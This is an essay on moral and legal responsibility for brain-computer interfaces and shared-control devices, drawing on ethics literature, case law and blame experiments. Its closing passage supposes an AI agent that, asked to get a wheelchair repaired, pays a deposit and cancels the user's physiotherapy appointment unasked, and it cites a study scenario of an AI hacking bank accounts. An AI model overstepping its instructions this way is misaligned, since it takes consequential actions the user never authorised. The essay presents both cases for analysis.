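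An unused veto can make a movement the user's in the weak sense that she knowingly let it happen. It is hers in the stronger sense, that she did it, because she wanted the cup and reached for it. According to the Wyss Center's *Who is responsible if a brain controlled robot drops a baby*, experts writing in *Science* in 2017 proposed a veto for every semi-autonomous system, which is good advice for safety whatever its effect on authorship.

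### When a patient should not hold the switch

A brain stimulator may alter the judgement its user needs to decide whether to stop it. Brown and colleagues describe a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic about three years after surgery for Parkinson's disease. Medication didn't help. Adjusting the stimulation ended the mania, but without stimulation he could not leave his bed. His doctors thought it unethical to let him decide about his treatment while the device was on, so they switched it off before asking him. He and his doctors eventually chose to turn it back on and have him committed to a psychiatric hospital.

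Asking him with the device off was sensible, since the stimulation was distorting his judgement. But Brown and colleagues ask what would keep a person from changing his mind once the stimulation resumed. The method also depends on the patient being clear-headed without stimulation. In severe depression, the illness itself may distort judgement, and a patient might refuse treatment with her stimulator off but value it with the stimulator on. Neither state is neutral, so if her answers differ, a preference she stated before the conflict arose is probably the best guide.

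Sometimes a patient can't use the switch. One man with Tourette's syndrome adjusted his stimulation with a handheld control. Above a certain level he became like an anxious child and cowered in a corner of his room, and he remembered none of it after the level came down. A right to turn the device down would not have helped him. Brown and colleagues also worry that high stimulation could lead someone to keep it high. People often enjoy mania. In another episode of her story, Janet makes ever riskier trades at work and feels fine while her friends worry.

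This is a better argument for limiting increases than for limiting decreases. Raising the dose can impair the judgement she would need to lower it again, so a ceiling protects her later ability to decide. Brown and colleagues suggest a stimulation "budget", in which the device measures the tremor and allows only as much stimulation as is needed to treat it. They note that a patient could get round this, even unintentionally, by constantly attempting delicate tasks that bring on the tremor.

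Switching off deserves more protection, because a patient who can't do it can't refuse the treatment. Taking that power away needs a specific reason, such as evidence that her refusal comes from her current state and not from a settled view. Betty's case, in which she wanted to stop the stimulation for her anorexia, shows how easily relatives can assume that such evidence exists. If stopping suddenly would be dangerous, lowering the stimulation slowly or requiring a call to the clinic first would restrict the patient less than locking the switch.

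Kellmeyer and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no one had yet developed criteria for when people may override medical devices and when devices may override people. A reasonable starting point is for the patient to agree on the limits with her clinicians while her judgement is sound, and for relatives to report changes without controlling the device. Many of Merner and colleagues' patients would accept this, since six months after surgery most wanted no control beyond an on-off switch. The patient must also know the limits. In one of Brown and colleagues' scenarios, a clinician accidentally lowers the maximum stimulation on Janet's device and nobody tells her. As she starts to pour coffee for her husband, her hand begins to shake. She calls for more stimulation but gets none, and the coffee burns his hand.

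## Is the user responsible for what a shared-control device does?

The clinician who lowered the limit on Janet's stimulator without telling her seems more to blame for the burn than Janet, whose hand spilled the coffee. A person deserves blame only if she did something wrong, but the law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

### What blame requires

According to Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu's *When Thinking is Doing* (2020), people deciding whether to blame someone for a harm consider how much control she had over its cause, how far she could foresee the harm, and what she intended. A person who intended no harm can still deserve blame for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken.

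Whether the woman with the robot arm is to blame for the broken glass depends on why it broke. Here are three possibilities:

- **The swerve.** She tries to reach for the cup, the decoder misreads her attempt, and the arm swings into the glass.
- **The wrong cup.** The decoder reads her correctly, but the software infers that she wants a different cup, behind the glass, and knocks the glass over on the way.
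- **The careless reach.** Everything works normally. Her therapist has told her that the software steers the hand and ignores the elbow, but she reaches with the glass beside the elbow while watching television.

| | Control | Foresight | Intention or negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swerve | Over her attempt, not over the swerve | She knew the decoder sometimes errs, but not that it would err now | Neither, unless it was careless to reach past a glass at all |
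| The wrong cup | Over her steering, not over the software's guess | She knew the software guesses | Neither, unless she saw the mistake and had time to stop the arm |
| The careless reach | She could have waited or asked someone to move the glass | She knew about the elbow | Negligence |

She is mildly to blame for the careless reach. The other two cases are harder to judge, because anyone who knows a device sometimes fails also knows it will eventually break something. Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility follows from that general knowledge.

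### Is a BCI just a complicated tool?

Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that for judging blame a BCI is like any other complex tool. On this view, it is confused to require that we find out whether the decoder read a user's intention correctly before we judge her.

Car accidents suggest why he might be right. When a driver hits a cyclist, people ask what she was trying to do, what she knew about the car, and whether she was driving carefully. If her brakes failed without warning, she has an excuse because she had no reason to expect it. The same questions apply to the swerve and the wrong cup. The engineer who has to fix the device needs to know whether the fault lay in the decoder or in the intent inference, but that hardly affects whether the woman is to blame.

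Correct decoding is also neither necessary nor sufficient for blame. Suppose she tries to throw the glass at her brother-in-law, the decoder mistakes this for a reach towards the cup, and the arm happens to knock the glass into his lap. She is to blame for trying, even though the decoder got her intention wrong. But she is not to blame if the decoder reads her intention correctly and the arm hands a guest a drink that, unknown to her, contains something he is allergic to.

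The main difficulty for the tool view is finding evidence of what the user attempted. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues point out in *Doing Things with Thoughts* (2018) that a bodily movement directs an ordinary tool, and that observers can tell the movement from the tool. A witness can see whether a driver's foot was on the brake. A BCI user may not move at all, so the decoder's output is often the best record of what she attempted, but its accuracy is in doubt.

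Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu illustrate this with Bob, who controls a robot arm by vividly imagining its movements. During a heated argument the arm punches Alex in the head, and Bob says he didn't mean it. If Bob had used his own arm, few people would believe him. With the robot arm, they would have to ask whether he meant to produce the brain activity, whether the device decoded it correctly, and whether something else went wrong. This is compatible with Rathkopf's view. Blame depends on what Bob was trying to do, and the decoder's accuracy is part of the evidence about that.

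"Tool" also covers very different things. The scoping review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (2017) found ethicists who compare a BCI user to a driver, a dog's owner and a parent. A working car goes where the driver steers it, whereas a dog has aims of its own, and its owner is responsible for how she trained and restrained it. A robot arm becomes more like the dog as its software makes more of the decisions, except that the manufacturer, not the user, did most of the training.

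### When a passing thought moves the arm

A tool normally stays still until someone uses it, but a BCI may act on something its user only thought. Rainey and colleagues argue that this is more than a fault engineers will eventually fix. A person can want coffee the whole time she reads a newspaper before she gets up to make it. Nobody knows what in the brain turns her plan into action. Until someone does, designers can't build a device that reliably waits for that trigger, which limits how much control even a very skilled user can have.

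Miller, in *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes a professor, Paul, whose prosthetic arms are controlled by a BCI. In a dull faculty meeting his mind wanders, and he finds himself imagining throwing his water in a colleague's face. The device treats the image as a command and throws the water. Miller thinks that Paul is not to blame, because the image came to him unbidden, and if he isn't to blame for the image then he isn't to blame for what it caused. This seems right as long as Paul had no reason to expect the arms to act on the image, but if they had done the same thing at the last two meetings, he should have put the glass down.

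Responsibility is harder to judge when the device acts on a deliberate thought. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, discusses Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, who plays chess on a computer through his implant. Suppose he is choosing between moving a pawn to d3 and to d4, and pictures both. If the device plays d4 while he is still deciding, he was thinking about d4 on purpose and wanted to make a move, but he had not chosen d4. Mehta calls the result voluntary but unintentional, and argues that it could happen because considering a move and intending it produce overlapping brain activity, with no known marker to separate them.

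The argument shows that this mistake is possible, not that it is common. Moving a chess piece with a cursor takes several commands, so a passing thought would rarely complete a move. A device that reads a goal once and then carries out the whole movement, as Li and colleagues' simulated arm did, is much more vulnerable to the mistake. Designers can therefore make accidental triggering rarer by requiring several consistent signals before the device does anything that is hard to undo, though this doesn't solve the puzzle about intention.

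### Is it careless to rely on a device that makes mistakes?

Rainey and colleagues note that a BCI's unreliability gives its users less control than other people have, which suggests less blame. But users know this and use the device anyway, which suggests more blame, or even recklessness.

Rainey and colleagues' solution depends on why someone uses the device. Nina has a severe disability and needs a brain-controlled wheelchair to live as she wants. Rick could manage without BCIs but enjoys them. If each accidentally drives a wheelchair into a bystander, Rick is more to blame, since he had no need to take the risk. In Nina's case, Rainey and colleagues borrow the idea of "reasonable adjustment" from British employment law, which requires employers to make allowances for disabled staff.

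Nina's responsibility depends on what went wrong. She is blameless if the wheelchair malfunctioned or responded too slowly for her to correct it. If controlling it absorbed her so much that she never saw the bystander, she may be partly responsible, and Rainey and colleagues would offer her more training. If she failed to consider the chance of hitting him, she is responsible.

A rough calculation helps explain both verdicts. Suppose the woman's arm swerves on one reach in 200, she makes 40 reaches a day, and a glass is within range on one reach in ten. She will break a glass about every 50 days. She can predict this, but that alone doesn't make her careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as skipping a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the glass costs $4, reaching past it costs her 2 cents on average,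 and calling a carer to clear the table every time would be far more trouble than that. If a pan of boiling oil is there instead, beside a child, and a burn is as bad as losing $100,000, the expected harm of one reach is $500, so she should wait.

Need matters because it changes how much someone gives up by taking the precaution of leaving the wheelchair at home. Rick gives up an afternoon's fun, and Nina gives up going out. Where and how they drive matters too. Rick does nothing wrong by driving round an empty field, but Nina would be careless to drive at full speed through a crowded playground.

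### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

Kellmeyer and colleagues worry about an "accountability gap". If an implant fails to detect a seizure and someone gets hurt, they ask whether the injured person should sue the patient, the programmer, the company or the regulator, and whether responsibility might be divided among so many parties that nobody can be held accountable. They hold a user more responsible the more she is "in the loop", for example when her device warns her of a rising risk.

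That rule works for the seizure warning, because the warning is about what causes the harm, but it works less well for the robot arm. If the manufacturer adds a button that the woman must press before each reach, she is more involved in the action but knows no more about the elbow than before. It would be unfair to blame her more for the glass, and if pressing the button did shift the blame, manufacturers would have a reason to add buttons that help nobody.

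A responsibility gap would be a harm that somebody ought to answer for although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. If the engineers tested the arm thoroughly, the therapist explained it, the woman took care and the arm swerved anyway, the harm is an accident and not a gap. Nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a healthy tree falls on a parked car, and the remaining question is who pays for the glass. The most likely example of a gap is an arm that keeps injuring people even though each of the many people who built it did a small and defensible part of the work. Even then, somebody usually decided to keep selling it after reports of injuries came in.

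Lawyers tend to find less of a gap in responsibility than philosophers do. According to a summary by the European research project INTERFACES, Christoph Bublitz and colleagues applied general legal principles, mainly from European civil law, to typical cases of BCI use in a 2018 article. They concluded that the user will usually be responsible, even if a self-learning algorithm controlled the harmful movement. Using a machine that could "foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences" is enough for negligence. They see the new problem as one of evidence, because it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the BCI started a movement.

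Taken literally, their standard for negligence would make the woman careless whenever she reached for anything near a glass, however small the expected harm. They seem to see this problem, since they also suggest reconsidering negligence for people who use BCIs to restore lost abilities. For compensation they favour strict liability, under which a person pays for harm even when not at fault. This would compensate the owner of the glass, but it would also make disabled people pay for the unreliability of devices they can't do without. Insurance or a public fund could pay instead.

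More than one person can be to blame. If an engineer ignored reports about the elbow and the woman ignored her therapist's warning, each is to blame for their own carelessness, and neither's fault reduces the other's. But there is only one glass to pay for, so a court has to divide the cost.

### Can bad luck make a BCI user more blameworthy?

Miller argues that people who depend on BCIs may face a kind of moral luck that other people don't. Moral luck occurs when how much someone is to blame depends partly on things beyond her control. In the usual example, two equally reckless drivers swerve onto the pavement but only one kills a pedestrian, and many people blame that driver more.

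In Miller's central case, Terry is on top of a skyscraper with his business rival, Gary. He forms a plan to push Gary off on another occasion if their dealings go badly. Moments later his conscience troubles him and he drops the plan. Barry forms the same plan in the same situation, but a BCI controls his prosthetic arms. The device mistakes his plan for a command to act now, and the arms push Gary to his death. Barry would also have dropped the plan. He had learned in training that BCIs can make this mistake, but he wasn't thinking about it on the roof.

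Miller's first problem is about blame. Barry and Terry differ only in something beyond Barry's control, so they seem equally to blame. Yet Barry's plan led to a death he could have foreseen, so he also seems more to blame than Terry.

The second is about punishment. Jerry can't afford to repair a car that sometimes veers to the right, and he has no other way to get to work. One evening it veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter. Barry's device, like Jerry's car, had a known fault, so Barry seems to deserve punishment too, although Terry deserves none.

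Miller considers several answers. One is that Barry had more control than Terry, because he knew about the risk and could have refrained from making the plan. Another is that both men deserve punishment, but Terry took no step towards killing anyone. A third is that Barry is to blame for the death but shouldn't be punished, which Miller finds implausible for something so serious. He defends a fourth answer, that Barry isn't to blame for the death at all.

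Miller argues that it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she could reasonably be expected to avoid it, which requires that she could reasonably be expected to foresee it. Barry could have foreseen the death, but expecting him to do so would mean expecting BCI users to check every plan, however fleeting, for what the device might do with it. Miller cites focus groups on a brain-controlled spelling device, in which four of eight groups raised concerns about the mental fatigue of using it. In his view, someone who relies on a BCI all day can't be expected to also monitor her thoughts.

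Miller argues that users like Barry would have to watch out for more than murderous plans. In Miller's example, Carrie has left some earnings off her tax return and decides to submit it once she has answered a text message. Her BCI has her prosthetic hand press "enter" immediately, although she would have changed her mind. Miller says there could be indefinitely many such cases, so the list of plans to watch for would become unmanageable.

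This reasoning works for Carrie but not for Barry. Even if people can't monitor all their plans, we can reasonably expect a man who is planning to kill the person next to him on a roof to remember that his arms sometimes act early. In a footnote Miller mentions a hybrid view, on which users are to blame for what follows from murderous or violent plans but not from more ordinary ones. This seems more plausible than his main answer, and it adds little to BCI users' duties, since everyone already has a duty not to plan a murder. But in the worst cases it makes blame depend on luck again, because Terry broke the same duty and nobody died.

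Another possible solution to the first problem is to say that Barry is to blame for *more things* than Terry, but not to a greater degree. Barry is responsible for a plan and a death, and Terry only for a plan, but they are equally bad people. Miller sets this view aside because he wants to know what follows if outcomes do affect the degree of blame. It would not solve the problem about punishment anyway, because criminal penalties depend heavily on what happened.

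Miller's own answer also depends on how often the device fails. If it has mistaken a plan for a command three times this month, it becomes reasonable to expect Barry to think of the risk. Miller concedes in another footnote that whether the risk occurs to Barry on the roof is partly luck. If it had occurred to him, he would have lost his excuse.

All of this concerns users with bad intentions. If the woman plans to move the glass after her coffee, but the arm moves it now and drops it, she did nothing wrong by making the plan or relying on the device. Miller compares such reliance to using a toaster that could start a fire.

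The woman might still feel worse about the glass than a visitor who only saw it fall. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. Miller thinks this may be the right response for Barry. It also fits the woman, who can tell her daughter she is sorry about the glass without admitting fault.

### The law

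Criminal law generally requires an act, and many legal systems define an act as a bodily movement. Steinert and colleagues cite the US Model Penal Code, which excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. They also cite German law, where scholars describe an act as a bodily movement controlled by the will. Read literally, these definitions imply that someone who deliberately flies a drone into a crowd by thought alone has not acted, because her body stayed still. Judges can't simply stretch the wording, since a basic principle of criminal law forbids punishment without a law that covers the case.

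Steinert and colleagues suggest that courts might treat a prosthetic limb as part of the body, but not a machine in another place. When Noel and colleagues' equipment stimulated a man's forearm in response to his brain signals, his own hand closed, which is plainly a bodily movement. If a table-mounted robot hand had closed in response to the same signals, that might not count as one. It is hard to see why his guilt for breaking a glass should depend on which hand closed.

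Both Steinert's and Rainey's groups want to broaden the definition. Steinert and colleagues consider the wording "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world", but they see a danger in it. If someone has sexual thoughts about a person who somehow knows of them and is distressed, the thinking might qualify as an act with an external effect. Governments leave thoughts alone for good reasons, including freedom of thought. A narrower definition, such as operating a device through recorded brain activity, would cover the drone but not the thoughts. Courts would still need to require that acts be voluntary, or they could convict Paul for his daydream.

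Prosecutors can sometimes avoid the problem by pointing to something the person did earlier. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of Emil Decina, who had an epileptic seizure while driving and killed four children. The seizure wasn't voluntary, but he had chosen to drive knowing that he might have one. Steinert and colleagues accept that a BCI user could be negligent in the same way, by using the device when she could foresee the harm. The comparison is less fair to someone who needs a BCI for every movement, because she can't give up the device as easily as Decina could have given up driving.

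A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes a hypothetical thought-controlled robot that goes out to buy groceries and runs over 40 people because its user controlled it carelessly. The user neither meant to hurt them nor physically did so. She may well have been negligent, but nobody should sell a shopping robot that runs people over unless its user tells it not to, and selling one is a matter of product liability.

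A European Union directive adopted in 2024 makes explicit that software is a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too technically complex to prove. This partly solves the evidence problem that Bublitz and colleagues identified, because the manufacturer often holds the records of what the decoder did. However, a device can make mistakes without being defective. The test is whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a decoder that errs once in 200 reaches may pass.

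American patients may find it harder to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe if the FDA approved it through its most demanding process. Claims that the manufacturer broke federal rules can survive.

Recent neurotechnology rules mostly concern matters other than responsibility. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It stresses mental privacy, freedom of thought and consent, but it isn't binding and doesn't settle who pays for a broken glass. Several US states have extended their privacy laws to brain data. In Germany, according to heise online's *Brain-Computer Interface* (2026), Kellmeyer, Bublitz and others have called for a moratorium on implants for non-medical purposes until researchers better understand their effects on the mind.

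The best-known court ruling on a brain-reading device is also about data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete its headset recordings of a former senator's brain activity. Neither Miller nor Rainey and colleagues cite a ruling about harm caused by a BCI-controlled movement, and there may not be one yet.

Liability for harm to others has also entered the debate about assisted suicide. In some countries a patient must take the lethal drug herself, which someone who is completely paralysed can't do. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* considers the argument that, if BCI users are liable for what they do to others through a device, they should also count as acting when they use it on themselves. But the two cases require different proof. Someone can be liable for a careless spill without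 proof that she meant it, whereas ending her own life is irreversible and requires very strong proof that she meant to. A decoder could therefore be good enough to hold a user liable for a spill but nowhere near good enough to establish that she intended to die.

### Is feeling like the author evidence of responsibility?

If the records are unclear, we can ask the user whether she felt that she did it, but this feeling is least useful in accidents. Interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?* agree with most of the experiments that it depends partly on the device producing what the user had in mind. The woman would therefore probably feel that neither the elbow's movement after the careless reach nor the swerve was her doing, although she is to blame only for the careless reach.

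Experimenters can also create a feeling of control. Most of Bashford and Mehring's volunteers felt in control of a virtual hand that was not connected to their brains, but it would be absurd to hold them responsible for what it did. In another study, Evans and colleagues weakened the feeling by reversing a cursor's movement, without making people's brain signals any less clear.

Feeling responsible is no more reliable than feeling in control. In the experiment by Nierula and colleagues, the women felt more responsible for breakages when they had imagined the virtual arm's movement, although the researchers had arranged every breakage.

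After a real accident, people also have reasons to slant their answers. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), an editorial, mentions research in which BCI users tended to deny responsibility for unsuccessful or harmful actions. Some of them may have been right, since BCIs misread people, but a denial made after something has gone wrong is weak evidence of whether the user was responsible.

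Her actions during the movement are better evidence. If she steers against the arm before it reaches the glass, she probably didn't want it to go there, and the device can record her steering. In the wrong-cup case, a good log would also show her steering towards one cup while the software assigned a high probability to another. The swerve is harder to judge, because a misread attempt and a deliberate lunge can look the same in the decoder's output. For the careless reach, neither the log nor her feelings would help much. The most useful witness would be the therapist, who knows whether anyone told her about the elbow.

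## Whom do people blame when a person and a machine act together?

If a robot arm knocks over a glass, an onlooker will probably blame someone before anyone reads the log. Experiments on how onlookers assign blame for accidents with BCIs or assistive arms appear to be scarce. The closest experiment, by Nierula and colleagues, measured how responsible women felt for objects that a virtual arm broke, not how others judged them. Most of the evidence about onlookers comes from their judgments of stories about cars.

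### What people say about brain-controlled actions

In *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology*, Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues (2021) showed a two-minute video about BCIs to a representative sample of 1,000 adults in Germany. Afterwards, 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for actions carried out through a BCI, and 5.8% disagreed. A survey cited in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* found that most BCI researchers also agreed.

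These answers are weak evidence of whom people would blame for an accident. Respondents were not asked about one, and the video showed a paralysed person successfully controlling a robot arm. Someone who holds a user responsible for what she does with a working device may judge her differently when the device misreads her intentions.

The nine users interviewed for *What is it like to use a BCI?* had more experience of errors. Two who wore EEG caps blamed their own poor concentration, and one of them reasoned that the computer "doesn't do this on purpose". Both users with implants pointed to faults in the technology. One said that when training went wrong, the engineers usually had to fix the hardware or software, because her brain was doing its part. The stakes in these sessions were low, since nothing of value broke.

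### When the driver and the car both fail

A person and software share control of a partly automated car, as they do with the robot arm, and one can sometimes correct the other. Awad and Levine (2020) wrote stories in which such a car kills a pedestrian. A main driver steers, and a second driver monitors and can intervene. Each can be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the experiments, how much each had caused the death.

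When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first experiment, making the mistake added 64 points. When both failed, they blamed the human more, but the size of the difference varied a great deal:

| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human when both failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| The same, compared with cars with one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
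| Dilemmas in which either one or five pedestrians die | 389 | 3.6 |
| Stories that looked like newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| The newspaper version with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last row is the best guide to public opinion. The difference is statistically reliable, and 33 of 40 demographic groups leaned the same way, but it is only 2.6 points, with about 66 for the machine and 69 for the human. That is weak support for Awad and Levine's warning that juries will go too easy on manufacturers.

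They also found that a machine gets less blame when its partner is human. When machines filled both roles and both failed, participants gave them 68 points. A machine that failed in the same way beside a human got 57 as the main driver and 53 as the monitor. The number of drivers can't explain the difference, because there were two in every case, but participants may have treated the two machines as a single culprit.

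Studies conflict on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In the first experiment of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about a lone driver who made a mistake and crashed, and they blamed machine drivers more than human ones. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one experiment in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious crash, and another in which they judged the automation more harshly.

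### Drivers who had little chance to react

When a partly automated car crashes, the driver often could not realistically have prevented it, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Dutch researchers tested whether onlookers take this into account by giving 250 licensed drivers one story each. In every story, the car had driven itself for a long time, suddenly needed the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to. The driver had been attentive, distracted for seconds, or distracted for minutes. The distraction was either the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind.

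Participants rated distracted drivers as about 31 points less aware of the situation, and less aware drivers as less able to take over. But a driver's ability to take over had almost no effect on how responsible participants held that driver. Distraction raised the driver's responsibility rating by about 10 points, and a wandering mind raised it as much as playing with the entertainment system did. The car and its manufacturer got far less blame than the driver, and their share did not grow as the driver became less able to act.

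One explanation is that participants blamed drivers for becoming distracted in the first place, just as the case against Emil Decina rested on his choice to drive. Many wrote that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and failed to do so. That complaint is reasonable for someone using a screen, but nobody chooses when their mind wanders. The researchers had not told participants how hard supervision is, and about 200 of the 250 rarely or never drove such cars, so better-informed people might answer differently.

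### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers.

If the idea is right, onlookers should blame the nearest human more than her control warrants, and her presence should reduce the blame on the machine and the people behind it. The Dutch results fit the first prediction, and the drop from 68 points to 57 or 53 fits the second.

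*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments outside driving, with 780 people. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In one version a nurse has to authorize each of the system's decisions, in another she intervenes only when necessary, and in a third she has no part once the system is running. Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the first two versions and very differently in the third.

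The second experiment also varied the quality of the system's design, including whether anybody properly understood what the system could and couldn't do. Poor design raised the blame on the hospital's IT staff and its board, though the effects were fairly small, but it did not lower the blame on the nurse. Contrary to the second prediction, then, the nurse did not shield the people above her from blame.

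If this carries over to assistive devices, adding a stop button to the robot arm could lead onlookers to blame the woman more for the glass, even if the arm moved too fast for her to use the button. The button would then help protect her from accidents but expose her to blame for those that still happen. Nobody has tested this with a robot arm.

### When the machine gets the blame

People sometimes blame humans and machines equally. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm (a standard of proper conduct), and they blamed humans and machines to the same degree. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

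This differs from the results of Awad and Levine, perhaps because one of the two drivers in their cars was there to catch the other's mistakes. But participants gave the human extra blame both as the main driver and as the monitor, so the duty to supervise can't be the whole explanation. There was also no trade-off between the parties in the hospital experiment, where blame on the board rose but blame on the nurse didn't change. People may shift blame between those who act on the spot, but blame those who made decisions earlier without taking blame away from anyone else.

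Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the machine decided. In each of their stories a user gives an AI system an instruction or simply interacts with it, and the AI takes money by hacking bank accounts. More than 50 people read each version and rated each party from 0 to 100:

| What the AI decided | User's blame | AI's blame | User as cause | AI as cause |
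|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 |
| The means; the user only asked for money | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 |
| The goal and the means | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 |

Blame moved to the AI once it chose the means, and did not change further when it also chose the goal. The second row resembles the cup case, in which the woman chooses the cup and the software chooses the path, so it suggests that onlookers would hold the software mainly responsible for the elbow swinging wide. The comparison is imperfect because part of the AI's blame must come from the seriousness of hacking a bank, which is a crime, whereas swinging an elbow wide is only clumsy.

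Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a person chose to hack the banks. Participants gave the person 94 points of blame and the AI about 25. They had given the AI 74 points when it made the same choice, which was less than the person got for it but still most of the blame in that case.

In further experiments they added other parties. Participants rated a developer who had skipped security tests about as much a cause as the AI, and including the developer lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, had a similar effect. In the version where the user only asked for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The two figures come from separately recruited groups, and the second group was older on average, so the description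 may not account for the whole drop. Still, onlookers might blame a BCI user less if they heard about the decoder, the intent inference and the grip software separately rather than about "the arm".

### Does it have to be AI?

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied a machine that only gives warnings. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as a car with right of way approached. The driver's AI assistant was on or off, it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the story ended with or without a crash. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

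After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the assistant had been on, and the assistant's 47 points higher, but they still held the driver much more responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with the assistant on and the assistant's was 137 points higher, which made the two ratings about equal. The assistant therefore got much more credit than blame. Whether it used voice or vibration made no difference, and participants consistently described it as a tool.

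In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story with a mechanical warning system instead. They held the device no more responsible when it was on than when it was off, so people do seem to assign AI responsibility that they don't assign to an ordinary tool. Longin and colleagues also conclude that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility, but their evidence for this is weaker. The driver's rating fell by 17 points when the mechanical device was on. This drop was not statistically reliable in their model, but the confidence interval for the raw difference (6 to 29 points) excludes zero, and they report no direct test of whether the drop differs from the 28-point drop with AI. They also never tested the mechanical device in a story with a good outcome, so we don't know whether people would have given it credit.

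People can blame a machine slightly more simply because it is called an autonomous robot. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) described 24 accidents in which either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine" injured someone. The 145 participants in the first experiment blamed the robot more, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, apparently because they credited it with more ability to plan and control itself. They blamed the safety manager equally in both versions. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an earlier experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more credit or blame to a robot that behaved autonomously, even if its autonomy did not directly contribute to the task.

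These results limit the idea of the moral crumple zone. People readily blame a machine they see as making its own decisions, and doing so does not always reduce the blame on the humans. The idea fits best when a person has a recognized duty to supervise. Onlookers then judge her by that duty and pay little attention to whether she could have fulfilled it.

### From stories to courts, carers and users

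Participants in the shared-driving experiments were always told who had done what, but after an accident with a BCI, often nobody knows. If the decoder misreads the woman and the arm swings into the glass, these experiments predict that people who know about the misreading will blame the machine. Someone who only sees the arm move may assume that she meant it to or was careless. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* argues that responsibility is harder to sort out with a BCI than with a self-driving car because a BCI depends on the user's voluntary control of her brain activity. Onlookers might judge the woman more gently than the drivers in the experiments because she, like Nina, needs her device, or they might doubt her competence.

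Legal outcomes only partly match the predictions. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability, and the backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That looks like a moral crumple zone. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held both the driver and Tesla responsible for a fatal crash that happened with Autopilot on. Like Awad and Levine's participants, the jury blamed the human more, assigning two thirds of the responsibility to the driver. It assigned the other third to Tesla and ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

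Jurors hear experts and lawyers for weeks, while participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs. Awad and Levine argue that hypothetical stories predict people's judgements of others better than they predict people's own behaviour, which is some reason to trust the direction of the results. The size of the results is less reliable, since it changed so much between their own samples. After *Riegel*, many American claims about medical implants may never reach a jury.

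Nobody seems to have measured how carers assign blame. A carer who sees the arm every day knows how often it swerves, unlike someone who reads a single story about it. Familiarity could also lead carers to blame the device too quickly. One patient in Klein's focus group described a family that blamed the stimulator for every bad day.

For users, losing credit may matter as much as being blamed. Some psychiatric patients in Klein and colleagues' study feared losing credit, and Longin and colleagues' results suggest they had reason to, because participants gave the driver less responsibility for avoiding a crash when an AI had helped. Guests may be quicker to credit the software when the woman picks up her cup than to blame it for the glass.

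## What do these findings imply for people who delegate actions to AI agents?

Suppose the woman's wheelchair breaks. Using her implant to move a cursor, she types "Get my wheelchair repaired before Friday" and goes to sleep. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems for a user, compares repair shops, emails two and pays one a deposit from her account. The shop's only free slot is on Thursday morning, so the agent cancels her physiotherapy. When she wakes up, she finds a message that the repair is booked.

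The cancelled appointment resembles the broken glass. She wanted the repair, as she had wanted the cup, and something happened along the way that she hadn't thought about. But the two cases differ greatly.

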